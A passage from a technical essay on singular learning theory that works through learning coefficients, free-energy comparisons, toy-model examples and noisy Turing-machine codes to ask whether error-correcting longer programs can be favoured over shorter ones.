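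Bayesian model selection penalises $\lambda \log n$ at leading order, whether or not the model is regular. The penalty is large if the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks quickly as the required accuracy increases. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that the length of a suitable code has the same leading terms, but this code is built from volumes of parameters, and its length is not that of the shortest program.

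To compute $\lambda$, we look for coordinates $u$ in which $K$ is a product of even powers and the prior density behaves like a product of powers too:

$$K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \text{density} \propto |u_1^{h_1} \cdots u_d^{h_d}|, \qquad \lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}.$$

The number of coordinates that tie for the minimum is $m$. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that finitely many patches of such coordinates cover the optimal set whenever $K$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The model's $\lambda$ is the smallest among the patches. For example, $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is a sum, but substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$ turns it into the product $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$, whose second factor never vanishes. The substitution also multiplies areas by $|u_1|$. So $k_1 = 1$ and $h_1 = 1$, which gives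 $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, the correct value for a regular model with two parameters.

### What a parameter costs

Suppose each parameter has a uniform prior between $-1$ and $1$. For $K = w^2$, the condition $K < \varepsilon$ means $|w| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. For $K = w^4$, it means $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. With 10,000 examples, the data confine $w$ to within about 0.01 of zero in the quadratic case and about 0.1 in the quartic case. Changing an unused parameter does not change $K$, so the parameter does not reduce the volume and adds nothing to $\lambda$.

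The case $K = w_1^2w_2^2$ has the same shape as the ReLU neuron that should contribute nothing. For a given $w_1$, the other parameter must satisfy $|w_2| < \sqrt\varepsilon/|w_1|$, which is no restriction at all when $|w_1| < \sqrt\varepsilon$. Adding up over $w_1$ gives

$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt\varepsilon + \int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^1 \frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{w_1}\,dw_1 = \sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right),$$

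so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross, which get wider towards the centre.

The table lists the penalty for each case in nats at $n = 10{,}000$, computed first from the terms in $\lambda$ and $m$ and then from the exact integral of $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}$.

| $K$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ | Exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 9.21 | 9.45 |
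| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.73 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 2.38 | 3.01 |
| unused parameter | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two solutions fit equally well and differ only in one parameter, which is quartic in the first and quadratic in the second. The first solution gets about ten times as much posterior probability. Bayesian model selection also penalises the superfluous neuron's two weights, taken together, less than a single ordinary parameter.

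The penalty for the neuron is larger if the task needs it. Suppose the right contribution is $c\max(0,x)$ for some $c \ne 0$. Near a perfect setting with $b > 0$, the divergence is proportional to $(ab - c)^2$. The two weights can still vary together while keeping $ab = c$, so only one direction adds the usual half to $\lambda$. This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, and the leading terms come to 4.61 nats instead of 2.38. The architecture, prior and parameter count are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the true distribution.

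### When λ counts parameters

The learning coefficients of independent parts of a model add up. If $K = w_1^2 + \dots + w_r^2$ and the other $d - r$ parameters have no effect, then $\lambda = r/2$. Here $2\lambda$ is the number of parameters that have an effect, and BIC would be right if it counted only those. Singular learning theorists call these models minimally singular.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a worked example. The network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges all six features as the corners of a hexagon, and another arranges five as a pentagon and omits the sixth. The network has 18 parameters (two weights and a bias for each feature), but rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the loss. In the hexagon, the 17 remaining directions all affect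 the loss, and $\lambda = 8.5$. In the pentagon, the omitted feature's two weights and bias are free to vary, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda = 7$.

Counting the parameters that affect the predictions gives the wrong penalty when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic in some direction. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) gives the example $K = w_1^2w_2^4$, which has a learning coefficient of $\lambda = 1/4$. Both parameters affect the predictions, yet together they add half as much to the penalty as one ordinary parameter.

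Watanabe's 2012 paper includes a neural network with three parameters for which

$$K(a,b,c) = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4.$$

The perfect settings are the points where $c = 0$ and either $a$ or $b$ is also zero, so they form two crossing lines. The correct value is $\lambda = 3/4$, whereas counting $1/2$ for each parameter gives $3/2$, and counting $1/2$ for each of the two directions that lead away from a line gives $1$. Near a point on the line $b = c = 0$ with $a \ne 0$, replacing $c$ with the coordinate $c' = ab + c$ gives $K = c'^2 + a^2b^4$. This is quadratic in $c'$ but quartic in $b$, so the two directions contribute $1/2$ and $1/4$ to $\lambda$. At $n = 10{,}000$, the correct leading penalty is 6.9 nats, compared with 13.8 nats from counting every parameter and 9.2 nats from counting only the two directions.

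So half the number of effective parameters is a good guide to $\lambda$ only if the loss rises quadratically in every direction that changes the predictions. Otherwise, $\lambda$ also depends on how gently the loss rises, and it can differ between two solutions that use the same number of parameters.

### What the smaller terms can do

The term $(m-1)\log\log n$ grows so slowly that it is almost constant. For $m = 2$, it is 2.2 nats at ten thousand examples and 3.0 at a billion. It still matters when values of $\lambda$ differ by only a fraction. In the table, it brings the cost of $w_1^2w_2^2$ close to that of $w^4$, although the learning coefficient is twice as large. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the average of Watanabe's criterion, a computable stand-in for the free energy, lacks the $\log\log n$ term, so the criterion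 overstates the free energy when $m$ exceeds 1.

The remaining term $R_n$ contains everything that the exponent leaves out, including the steepness of the loss and the height of the prior. Suppose that one solution has $K = w^2$ and another has $K = bw^4$ for some large number $b$, with the same flat prior near zero. The exact integrals are

$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}, \qquad \int e^{-nbw^4}dw = \frac{2\,\Gamma(5/4)}{(nb)^{1/4}},$$

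where $\Gamma(5/4) \approx 0.906$. The quartic integral is larger only if

$$n > b\left(\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2\,\Gamma(5/4)}\right)^{4} \approx 0.91\,b.$$

If $b$ is one million, the quadratic solution has the larger integral until there are about 914,000 examples, even though its $\lambda$ is twice as large. At 10,000 examples, its integral is three times as large as the quartic one. This is because $bw^4$ is smaller than $w^2$ only when $|w| < 1/\sqrt b$, which here means within 0.001 of zero, and 10,000 examples confine the quadratic parameter only to within about 0.01. At that scale, the flat floor of the quartic valley is too narrow to make up for its steeper walls.

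Murfet and Troiani expect some lower-order terms to play a significant role when the task is to infer a program from examples, and they describe the focus on the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory. Before claiming that a real network favours one solution because its $\lambda$ is smaller, we therefore need to know that the difference in $\lambda\log n$ exceeds the differences in the other terms at the actual sample size.

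### How a wrong solution can lead

The free energy formula also applies to part of a model. For a local minimum $w^*$ of the expected loss, Lau and colleagues restrict the integral to a small ball around it and define the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) as the exponent for that ball. (They also devised a way of estimating it in large networks.) Provided that $w^*$ is at least as degenerate as the other equally good points in the ball, the free energy of the region is

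$$F_n(\text{region}) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

If two regions contain solutions with identical predictions, the loss terms cancel on every dataset. At leading order, the ratio of the regions' posterior probabilities is then $n$ to the power of the difference in their learning coefficients. A difference of one gives odds of 10,000 to 1 at $n = 10{,}000$.

If the predictions differ, accuracy competes with degeneracy. Suppose that an accurate solution has $\lambda = 50$, while a slightly wrong one has $\lambda = 40$ and an expected loss that is higher by 0.001 nats per example. Leaving out the smaller terms, the wrong solution has the lower free energy as long as

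$$0.001\,n < 10\log n,$$

which holds until $n$ is about 117,000. Its lead is greatest at $n = 10{,}000$, where it saves 92 nats on complexity and loses only 10 on accuracy. After the crossover, the balance changes quickly. With 10,000 more examples, the odds in favour of the accurate solution are already about 10,000 to 1.

These figures use average losses. If the accurate solution matches the truth, the total difference in loss at the crossover on a particular dataset is typically about 15 nats above or below its average. That can make the switch happen about 17,000 examples earlier or later.

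The pentagon and the hexagon from the toy model trade off in the same way. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819. If we use these losses in the free energy formula and again leave out the smaller terms, the hexagon has the lower free energy once $0.02055\,n$ exceeds $1.5\log n$, at about 445 examples. The simpler pentagon is favoured only on datasets smaller than this, because leaving out a feature reduces accuracy a lot and complexity only a little.

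With a crossover of this kind, a preference for low $\lambda$ does more than break ties between perfect solutions. At moderate sample sizes, it can make the posterior concentrate on an imperfect solution. The free energy alone does not determine whether this is good for prediction.

### From free energy to prediction

A Bayesian learner predicts a new output by averaging $p(y \mid x, w)$ over the posterior. Its generalisation loss $G_n$ is the expected log loss of this averaged prediction on a new example. Because free energy is a running total of such losses, the average of $G_n$ over datasets equals the average of $F_{n+1} - F_n$. The term $nL$ contributes $L(w_0)$ to the difference, where $L(w_0)$ is the lowest expected loss that the model can achieve. The complexity term contributes $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, which is close to $\lambda/n$. This suggests

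$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where the last term is negligible compared with $1/n$. Watanabe proves the formula by a separate argument, since a small remainder in $F_n$ could in principle jump about from one $n$ to the next. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 examples, the expected excess is 0.005 nats per example.

The Occam bound also has a complexity term divided by $n$, but that term is the length of a program, and the bound limits the error rate with high probability at every sample size. Watanabe's formula gives the average excess log loss, and it holds only in the limit of large $n$. Because it is an equality rather than a bound, a model with a smaller $\lambda$ and the same $L(w_0)$ predicts better on average once $n$ is large enough.

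The region with the lowest free energy may not give the best next prediction, as Watanabe notes. In the example with learning coefficients of 50 and 40, a learner that used only the accurate region would have an expected excess loss of $50/n$, and one that used only the wrong region would have $0.001 + 40/n$. The accurate region predicts better once $n$ exceeds 10,000. But the wrong region has lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 117,000, because free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, and the wrong region had smaller losses on the early ones. At $n = 50{,}000$, its free energy is still 58 nats lower, so the posterior is almost entirely in the wrong region, where the expected excess loss is 0.0018 instead of 0.001. For the model as a whole, the formula $\lambda/n$ becomes accurate only after the last such crossover.

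A trained network is a single parameter setting, not an average over a posterior. A closer analogue is a learner that draws one parameter at random from the posterior and predicts with it. Its expected loss is

$$L(w_0) + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The *singular fluctuation* $\nu$ measures how much predictions still vary across plausible parameters. It is the limit, as $n$ grows, of $n/2$ times the posterior variance of the log probability that a parameter assigns to a new example, averaged over new examples and datasets. This variation adds extra error when we predict with a single parameter, but not when we average the predictions.

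Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, starting from a flat prior. After $n$ examples, the posterior mean differs from the true mean with variance $1/n$, and a random draw from the posterior adds another $1/n$. The expected excess loss is half the expected squared error, so it is $1/n$ for the draw and about $1/(2n)$ for the averaged prediction. Both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are therefore $1/2$. In singular models the two can differ, and a low $\lambda$ alone does not guarantee that a single draw predicts well.

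The gap between training and test loss depends on $\nu$. Watanabe shows that the expected training loss of the averaged prediction is $L(w_0) + (\lambda - 2\nu)/n$, up to smaller terms. Subtracting this from the expected generalisation loss leaves $2\nu/n$, because $\lambda$ cancels. So $\lambda$ describes how far a Bayesian learner's expected test loss is from the best achievable loss, which is not what machine learning researchers usually mean by the generalisation gap.

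According to Watanabe, picking the parameter with the lowest training loss is worse still in singular models. A large set of optimal parameters helps a Bayesian learner by increasing the volume near the optimum, but it gives a learner that only minimises training loss more ways to fit the noise. That learner's excess loss depends on the largest value of a random function over the whole set, so degeneracy can increase it. Using $\lambda$ to explain why trained networks generalise therefore requires an argument that training behaves more like sampling from the posterior than like a perfect search for the lowest training loss.

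### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe's conditions include independent examples, a bounded parameter space, and a log probability that is analytic in the parameters. ReLU networks do not meet the last condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the results, and that theorists can often relax them case by case. When a network fails a condition, the theorem no longer guarantees the formula for that network, though the formula may still hold.

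A more substantial condition applies to models that cannot match the truth exactly. All optimal parameters must give the same predictions, and the variance of the log probability ratio between an optimal parameter and any other must be at most a constant multiple of the difference in their expected loss. Both requirements hold automatically if some parameter matches the truth exactly or if the model is regular. Otherwise they can fail, and the free energy can then behave differently. Tasks in which another network generates the labels meet both requirements by construction. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume them for real data.

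The prior must also be positive at the optimal parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in regular models, violates this condition because it vanishes at singularities. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it spreads probability according to how distinguishable the predictions are. Watanabe notes that with this prior $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$, so degenerate solutions no longer receive a smaller penalty. The preference for degenerate solutions thus depends on both the geometry of the model and a prior that spreads probability fairly evenly over the weights.

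How the parameters are written can matter for the same reason. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, such as doubling one weight and halving another. But suppose $K = w^2$ and we replace $w$ with $v^3$. The model can still make exactly the same predictions, but $K$ is now $v^6$. With a uniform prior on $v$, the learning coefficient falls from $1/2$ to $1/6$. If we carry over the original prior, which has density proportional to $v^2$, it remains $1/2$. So $\lambda$ depends on the parametrisation and prior, much as description length depends on the language. For a neural network, the architecture and the usual priors fix both in advance, so $\lambda$ is at least a definite number.

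Finally, the theorem is asymptotic: it fixes the model and lets $n$ go to infinity. It does not specify how large $n$ must be before $\lambda\log n$ outweighs the remaining terms, so some critics say that it does not cover the regime in which generalisation is puzzling. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so we cannot assume that $\varepsilon = 1/n$ is small enough for the volume law to hold.

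Checking this for a particular network is hard because $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true distribution, and its exact value is known only for certain families of models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds at the singular points of the set of perfect parameters. An earlier formula covers the other points in a certain class of models, but in some cases its results are far from known values, which suggests that the singular points must be analysed too.

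## Can a longer program be simpler than a shorter one?

We can seldom calculate the learning coefficient of a neural network exactly. But we can bound the coefficient of a certain singular model by counting the errors that a program can tolerate. The model's parameters are the probabilities that a universal machine misreads the program's symbols. Murfet's example in *Simple versus Short* is based on this model, and Murfet and Troiani later worked out its geometry in detail.

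### A machine that misreads its program

A Turing machine moves along a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a table in which each row covers one combination of a state and a symbol. The row specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to move left, move right or stay.

A universal Turing machine can carry out any such table. Murfet and Troiani's version keeps the table on one tape (the description tape), the simulated machine's current state on another, and its working symbols on a third. To simulate one step, it scans the table for the row that matches the current state and symbol, then follows that row's instructions. After a fixed number $t$ of simulated steps, the output is the simulated machine's state, "accept" or "reject".

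The free energy formula needs parameters that can vary continuously, but changing a symbol in an ordinary program is always a jump. Murfet's construction allows continuous change by replacing each instruction with a probability distribution over possible values. An entry whose correct value is "accept" might be read as "accept" with probability 0.99 and as "reject" with probability 0.01, and the universal machine draws a new value each time it reads the entry. A table of such entries is a *noisy code*. The parameter $w$ lists the probabilities of all the wrong values, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

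With $a$ symbols and $b$ states, the table has $ab$ rows. Each row has $a-1$ wrong symbols to write, $b-1$ wrong states to enter and two wrong directions, so the table has $ab(a+b)$ parameters. For three symbols and two states, that is 30.

Only the instructions are unreliable. The input and the part of each row that specifies when the row applies are exact. Misread instructions can still put wrong symbols on the other tapes, and the rule about fresh values covers these symbols too. Each time a later step needs a symbol that depended on an uncertain instruction, the model draws the earlier values again independently, rather than reusing a stored result.

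An *error syndrome* is a record of which reads went wrong during a run and what the machine read instead. Once we fix the syndrome, the run is deterministic, so the probability of an output is the total probability of the syndromes that lead to it. This gives a distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$, and we can apply Bayes' rule to noisy codes as to any other statistical model.

Murfet and Troiani regard the ordinary programs as the real hypotheses. They include the noisy codes because executing a program always carries a small risk of misreading it. The errors also let us learn what a symbol does by disturbing it and watching the output. Misreading an entry that a program never uses has no effect, so that entry adds nothing to $\lambda$. Short programs therefore still have an advantage in the model, because all the tables have the same number of entries and a short program leaves more of them unused.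 From here on, a program's length is the number of symbols it uses.

To find $\lambda$, we need to know how the divergence $K$ grows near a correct program. Let $P(x, w)$ be the probability that the noisy code $w$ gives the wrong output on input $x$. Murfet and Troiani define

$$H(w) = \sum_x q(x)\,P(x,w)^2$$

and show that near a correct program the ratio of $K$ to $H$ stays between two positive constants. The two functions therefore have the same learning coefficient.

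The square depends on Murfet and Troiani's assumption that a small fraction of the observed outputs are coin flips, a fraction they also mix into the model's predictions. If the outputs were always correct, the divergence would be the average of $-\log(1-P)$, which is close to $P$ when $P$ is small. Every learning coefficient calculated below would be twice as large. The order of the programs by $\lambda$ would stay the same, but the number of examples needed to tell them apart would change a great deal.

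### What a protected symbol costs

Consider a single symbol of the program, and suppose that the machine reads all the others perfectly. The symbol has one possible wrong value, which comes up with probability $\varepsilon$ at each read, and the machine reads it $l$ times during a run. Let $N_b$ be the number of syndromes with exactly $b$ misreadings that lead to a wrong output. Each of them has probability $\varepsilon^b(1-\varepsilon)^{l-b}$, so

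$$P(\varepsilon) = \sum_{b=0}^{l} N_b\,\varepsilon^b(1-\varepsilon)^{l-b}.$$

If the output stays correct whenever there are at most $s$ misreadings, then $N_0, N_1, \dots, N_s$ are all zero. The first term that can remain is the one with $s+1$ misreadings:

$$P(\varepsilon) = N_{s+1}\,\varepsilon^{s+1} + \text{higher powers}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = N_{s+1}^2\,\varepsilon^{2(s+1)} + \text{higher powers}.$$

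In the central lemma, the range of $\varepsilon$ where $H$ is below a small level $\delta$ has length proportional to $\delta^{1/(2(s+1))}$, so the symbol's learning coefficient is $1/(2(s+1))$. The coefficient is even smaller if the program also still works under every pattern of $s+1$ misreadings.

For example, suppose that the machine reads a symbol three times and acts on the majority. It goes wrong if it misreads the symbol twice, which can happen in three ways, or all three times:

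$$P = 3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3.$$

If the machine misreads the symbol one time in a hundred, the output is wrong about three times in ten thousand. This symbol has $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If the machine reads a symbol once and misreading it makes the output wrong, that symbol has $s = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the same $\lambda$ as a parameter in a regular model.

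*Simple versus Short* gives a weaker bound, $\lambda \le 1/(s+2)$. Its proof expands $H$ in powers of $\varepsilon$. The coefficient of $\varepsilon^t$ is a sum of products $a_j a_{t-j}$, where $a_j$ is the coefficient of $\varepsilon^j$ in $P$ and is zero for $j \le s$. The post concludes that the coefficients of $H$ vanish up to $t = s+1$. But a product can be nonzero only if both indices are at least $s+1$, which requires $t \ge 2s+2$. The coefficients therefore vanish up to $t = 2s+1$, which gives the sharper bound.

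| Misreadings survived, $s$ | Bound in the 2024 post, $1/(s+2)$ | Sharper bound, $1/(2(s+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 |

The post's bound is correct but loose, and tightening it strengthens Murfet's point about equally long programs. If only one of two such programs corrects errors, counting the symbols they use would give both the same penalty. An error-corrected symbol is still in use, since enough misreadings of it will spoil the output, but it adds less to the penalty because the loss rises more slowly as misreadings increase. This is higher-order degeneracy, as with the quartic parameter in the previous section.

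### Which errors can a program correct?

The lemma covers one symbol at a time. For a whole program, we cannot assume that the output survives any $s$ misreadings, wherever they occur, because no program in this model meets that condition, even for $s = 1$. In the last simulated step, the machine reads which state to enter, and that state is the output. If it misreads this instruction, the output is wrong and no later step can correct it.

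The September 2026 version of Murfet and Troiani's paper deals with this by fixing a set $J$ of allowed errors and assuming that no others occur. Let $d_J$ be the number of errors in the set and $\lambda_J$ the learning coefficient of the restricted model. Their Corollary 7.2 says that, if the program gives the correct output on every input whenever at most $s$ allowed errors happen in a run, then

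$$\lambda_J \le \frac{d_J}{2(s+1)}.$$

We can see why by comparing volumes. Suppose every allowed error has probability at most $r$. A syndrome that spoils the output contains at least $s+1$ misreadings, so its probability is at most $r^{s+1}$. There are finitely many syndromes, so $P$ is at most a constant times $r^{s+1}$, and $H$ is at most a constant times $r^{2(s+1)}$. $H$ therefore stays below $\delta$ if all $d_J$ error probabilities are below a constant times $\delta^{1/(2(s+1))}$. These settings form a cube whose volume is proportional to $\delta^{d_J/(2(s+1))}$. The full region where $H < \delta$ is at least this large, so its exponent is at most $d_J/(2(s+1))$.

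Murfet and Troiani analyse a small machine with 30 possible errors. It still works after any single error from a set of 24, which gives $\lambda_J \le 6$, whereas 24 ordinary parameters would give 12.

The restriction limits what the corollary says about Bayesian learning. A learner that considers all noisy codes uses the full $\lambda$, not $\lambda_J$. However, the volume argument also works when the remaining errors are possible. Suppose that the program uses $k$ further symbols, each with one possible wrong value, and that a single misreading of any of them can be fatal. Their probabilities must then stay below a constant times $\sqrt\delta$, and the two groups together give

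$$\lambda \le \frac{d_J}{2(s+1)} + \frac{k}{2}.$$

Each unprotected symbol adds at most the usual one half to the program's complexity, so the unavoidable weak point at the end of the program does not cancel the benefit of protecting the rest.

### Storing a symbol three times

Error correction needs redundancy. In 1956, John von Neumann showed that a computer built from unreliable parts can compute reliably if it carries out each step several times and takes a majority vote. A program can get redundancy either by containing more symbols or by using the same symbols more often, and these have opposite effects on $\lambda$.

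Suppose that the program stores three copies of a symbol, reads each once and acts on the majority. Ignore the cost of the instructions for voting. The copies have separate error probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the output is wrong if the machine misreads two of them, so

$$P \approx w_1w_2 + w_1w_3 + w_2w_3.$$

Murfet and Troiani give a method for bounding $\lambda$ from the exponents of the terms in $H = P^2$. We plot each term as a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so that $w_1^2w_2^2$ becomes $(2,2,0)$. We take the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything further out in the positive directions, and find the point $(l, l, l)$ where the diagonal enters it. The bound is then $\lambda \le 1/l$. Here the region contains $(\tfrac43, \tfrac43, \tfrac43)$, the average of $(2,2,0)$, $(2,0,2)$ and $(0,2,2)$, and the diagonal cannot enter earlier because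 every term in $H$ has degree four. This gives $\lambda \le 3/4$. The bound is exact because the probabilities cannot be negative, so the terms of $P$ cannot cancel.

The three copies therefore cost $3/4$, more than the $1/2$ for a single unprotected symbol. Each copy is cheaper on its own, at $1/4$, but there are three of them. More copies make matters worse. With $2s+1$ copies, the program survives $s$ misreadings at a cost of

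$$\frac{2s+1}{2(s+1)},$$

which is $5/6$ for five copies and approaches 1 as the number grows. A program that protects itself this way is longer than the original and has a higher $\lambda$ too.

### Running the program three times

A loop can run the same stored program three times. *Simple versus Short* mentions repetition with a majority vote as an easy way to correct errors, but does not show when its benefit outweighs the extra code.

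Let the short program use $d$ symbols, each with one possible wrong value, and assume that misreading any one of them spoils the output on at least some inputs. The longer program runs these $d$ symbols three times on the same input and outputs the majority answer. It needs $k$ more symbols to preserve the input, count the runs and take the vote. As a worst case, assume that misreading any one of these can also spoil the output.

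For the short program,

$$P \approx c_1w_1 + \dots + c_dw_d,$$

where the $c_i$ are positive (or zero on inputs for which the symbol does not matter). Because the $w_i$ cannot be negative, a misreading of one symbol cannot make up for a misreading of another at this order. A small $P$ on all inputs forces every $w_i$ to be small, and $\lambda = d/2$.

For the longer program, write $q$ for this same sum, which is now the probability that a single run goes wrong. Two of the three runs fail with probability of about $3q^2$. With $v_1, \dots, v_k$ for the error probabilities of the extra symbols and positive constants $e_j$, we get

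$$P \approx e_1v_1 + \dots + e_kv_k + 3q^2.$$

To keep $H = P^2$ below $\delta$, each $v_j$ must be at most of order $\delta^{1/2}$, but each $w_i$ only has to be of order $\delta^{1/4}$. The learning coefficient is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac d4 + \frac k2.$$

The longer program has the lower $\lambda$ when $k < d/2$. This condition becomes easier to meet as $d$ increases, because the instructions for looping and voting need not grow with the program they repeat.

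This result depends on misreadings occurring independently each time the machine reads a symbol. If the machine misread a symbol once and then kept the wrong value, all three runs would make the same mistake and the vote couldn't correct it. The $d$ symbols would still add $d/2$ to the penalty, and the extra $k$ symbols would only increase it.

If $d = 100$ and $k = 20$, the short program has $\lambda = 50$ and the longer one has $\lambda = 25 + 10 = 35$. With 10,000 examples, the difference in $\lambda\log n$ is $15 \times 9.21$, or about 138 nats in favour of the longer program. If the prior also gives each program a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, as in Solomonoff's method, and each symbol is one bit, the 20 extra symbols add a penalty of $20\log 2$, or about 14 nats. On these leading terms, the longer program is still favoured by about 124 nats.

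### How much data does the longer program need?

The previous section showed that the terms left out of $\lambda\log n$ can reverse a comparison, and here they are very large. To include them, we must specify the model completely. We assume that every error probability has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, that the machine reads each symbol once per run, and that any misreading makes the answer wrong. The short program then gives the correct answer with probability $(1-w_1)\cdots(1-w_{100})$.

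If the observed outputs are always correct, the short program's integral has a simple form:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{100}\int_0^1 (1-w_i)^n\,dw_i = (n+1)^{-100}.$$

Each symbol adds $\log(n+1)$ nats, and the leading term $\lambda\log n$, with $\lambda = 100$, is almost exact. The longer program's integral has no such simple form, but we can evaluate it numerically. For noisy outputs, we use $K = P^2$, which is roughly right if about a fifth of the observed outputs are flipped. The table gives the results in nats for 10,000 examples, without any prior on length.

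| Observed outputs | Program | $\lambda$ | $\lambda \log n$ | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, $K = P^2$ | one run | 50 | 461 | 672 |
| Noisy, $K = P^2$ | three runs and a vote | 35 | 322 | 719 |
| Always correct | one run | 100 | 921 | 921 |
| Always correct | three runs and a vote | 70 | 645 | 912 |

With noisy outputs, the longer program's apparent lead of 138 nats becomes a deficit of about 47. With correct outputs, the leading terms put it 276 nats ahead, but the full calculation reduces its lead to about 10, less than the 14 nats the length prior would subtract.

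The leading terms are so inaccurate because the symbols share a single limit. In the noisy case, $w_1 + \dots + w_{100}$ has to be about 0.07 or less for a single run to be reliable enough. With three runs and a vote, the sum can rise to about 0.14. Voting therefore gives each symbol roughly twice as much room, whereas comparing $n^{-1/4}$ with $n^{-1/2}$ suggests ten times as much. The 20 extra symbols have to share a total of about 0.016, so together they add much more than $10\log n$.

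The learning coefficients still determine which program has the lower free energy as the data grow. In the noisy case, every tenfold increase in $n$ lowers the longer program's free energy by about 35 nats relative to the shorter one's. The two are equal at around 300,000 examples, or 800,000 with the length prior. If the outputs are always correct, about 12,000 examples are enough to offset the length prior. So a longer program can have a lower free energy than a shorter one that makes the same predictions, even when the prior penalises length. But in this example, the amount of data required with the length prior varies by a factor of almost seventy depending on the noise. From $\lambda$ alone, we would have expected the longer program to have the lower free energy at 10,000 examples in both cases.

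I think this weakens one use of Murfet's argument more than the argument itself. The example shows that Bayesian learning in a singular model can prefer error correction to brevity. But knowing that one of two programs corrects errors isn't enough to conclude that a learner with a realistic amount of data will prefer it.

### The price in running time

The longer program takes at least three times as many steps as the short one, so it is worse by two common standards of simplicity, length and speed. Its only advantage is its degeneracy. Leonid Levin's complexity measure combines length and speed by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. By this measure, the longer program is more complex by about $20 + \log_2 3$, or 21.6 bits, so a prior based on it ranks the two programs in the opposite order from $\lambda$.

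If Levin's measure were used as a prior, though, the longer program would soon catch up. Tripling the running time adds only $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats, to the 14-nat penalty for length. A prior that penalises every step can add far more. Suppose that one run takes 10,000 steps and that the prior divides a program's weight by $e$ for every 100 steps. The two extra runs then add 200 nats. In the noisy case, the longer program would need several hundred billion examples to catch up. It would eventually do so, because the prior penalty is fixed and the advantage in $\lambda\log n$ grows with $n$.

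Murfet and Troiani's model does not penalise programs more for running longer. Every program runs for the same number of steps $t$, and its output is whatever state it has reached by then. A program can therefore repeat steps without penalty up to this limit, but cannot continue past it. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that fixing $t$ is a limitation. Choosing a $t$ at which all the programs of interest have finished is not enough, because a run with misreadings may fail to stop even if the program normally does, and such runs also affect the geometry.

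The limit has a large influence on which program has the lowest $\lambda$. With $2s+1$ runs, the program survives $s$ misreadings, and its learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2(s+1)} + \frac k2.$$

If $d = 100$ and $k = 20$, this is 35 for three runs, 26.7 for five and 20 for nine, and it keeps falling towards 10 as the number of runs grows. Among these programs, the one with the lowest $\lambda$ is therefore always the one that repeats the calculation as many times as the step limit allows. If a run takes 10,000 steps and we ignore the time for voting, a limit of 20,000 steps is too low for a three-way vote, so the short program has the lowest $\lambda$. With a limit of 100,000 steps, the program that does the same calculation nine times has the lowest $\lambda$.

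## Can description length be repaired so that it fits neural networks?

Counting symbols, as in the comparison between the voting program and its shorter rival, is only one way to measure description length. In October 2025 Urdshals and colleagues constructed a code in which the length of part of a message equals the leading terms of the free energy. Murfet, who had warned in 2024 against treating the learning coefficient as a description length without a proof, led the project.

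### Sending a model, then the data

Suppose that a sender wants to transmit $n$ labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the network's architecture. In a *two-part code*, the sender first names a parameter setting $w$ and then encodes the labels using its predictions. A label to which the network gives probability $p$ takes $-\log p$ nats. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, this makes the usual training loss for classifiers a code length. The whole message takes

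$$\text{length of the name of } w \;+\; nL_n(w).$$

The minimum description length principle, mostly due to Jorma Rissanen, recommends the model with the shortest total message. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes that an "ideal" version of the principle uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the first part of the message, which describes the model, but practical versions do not.

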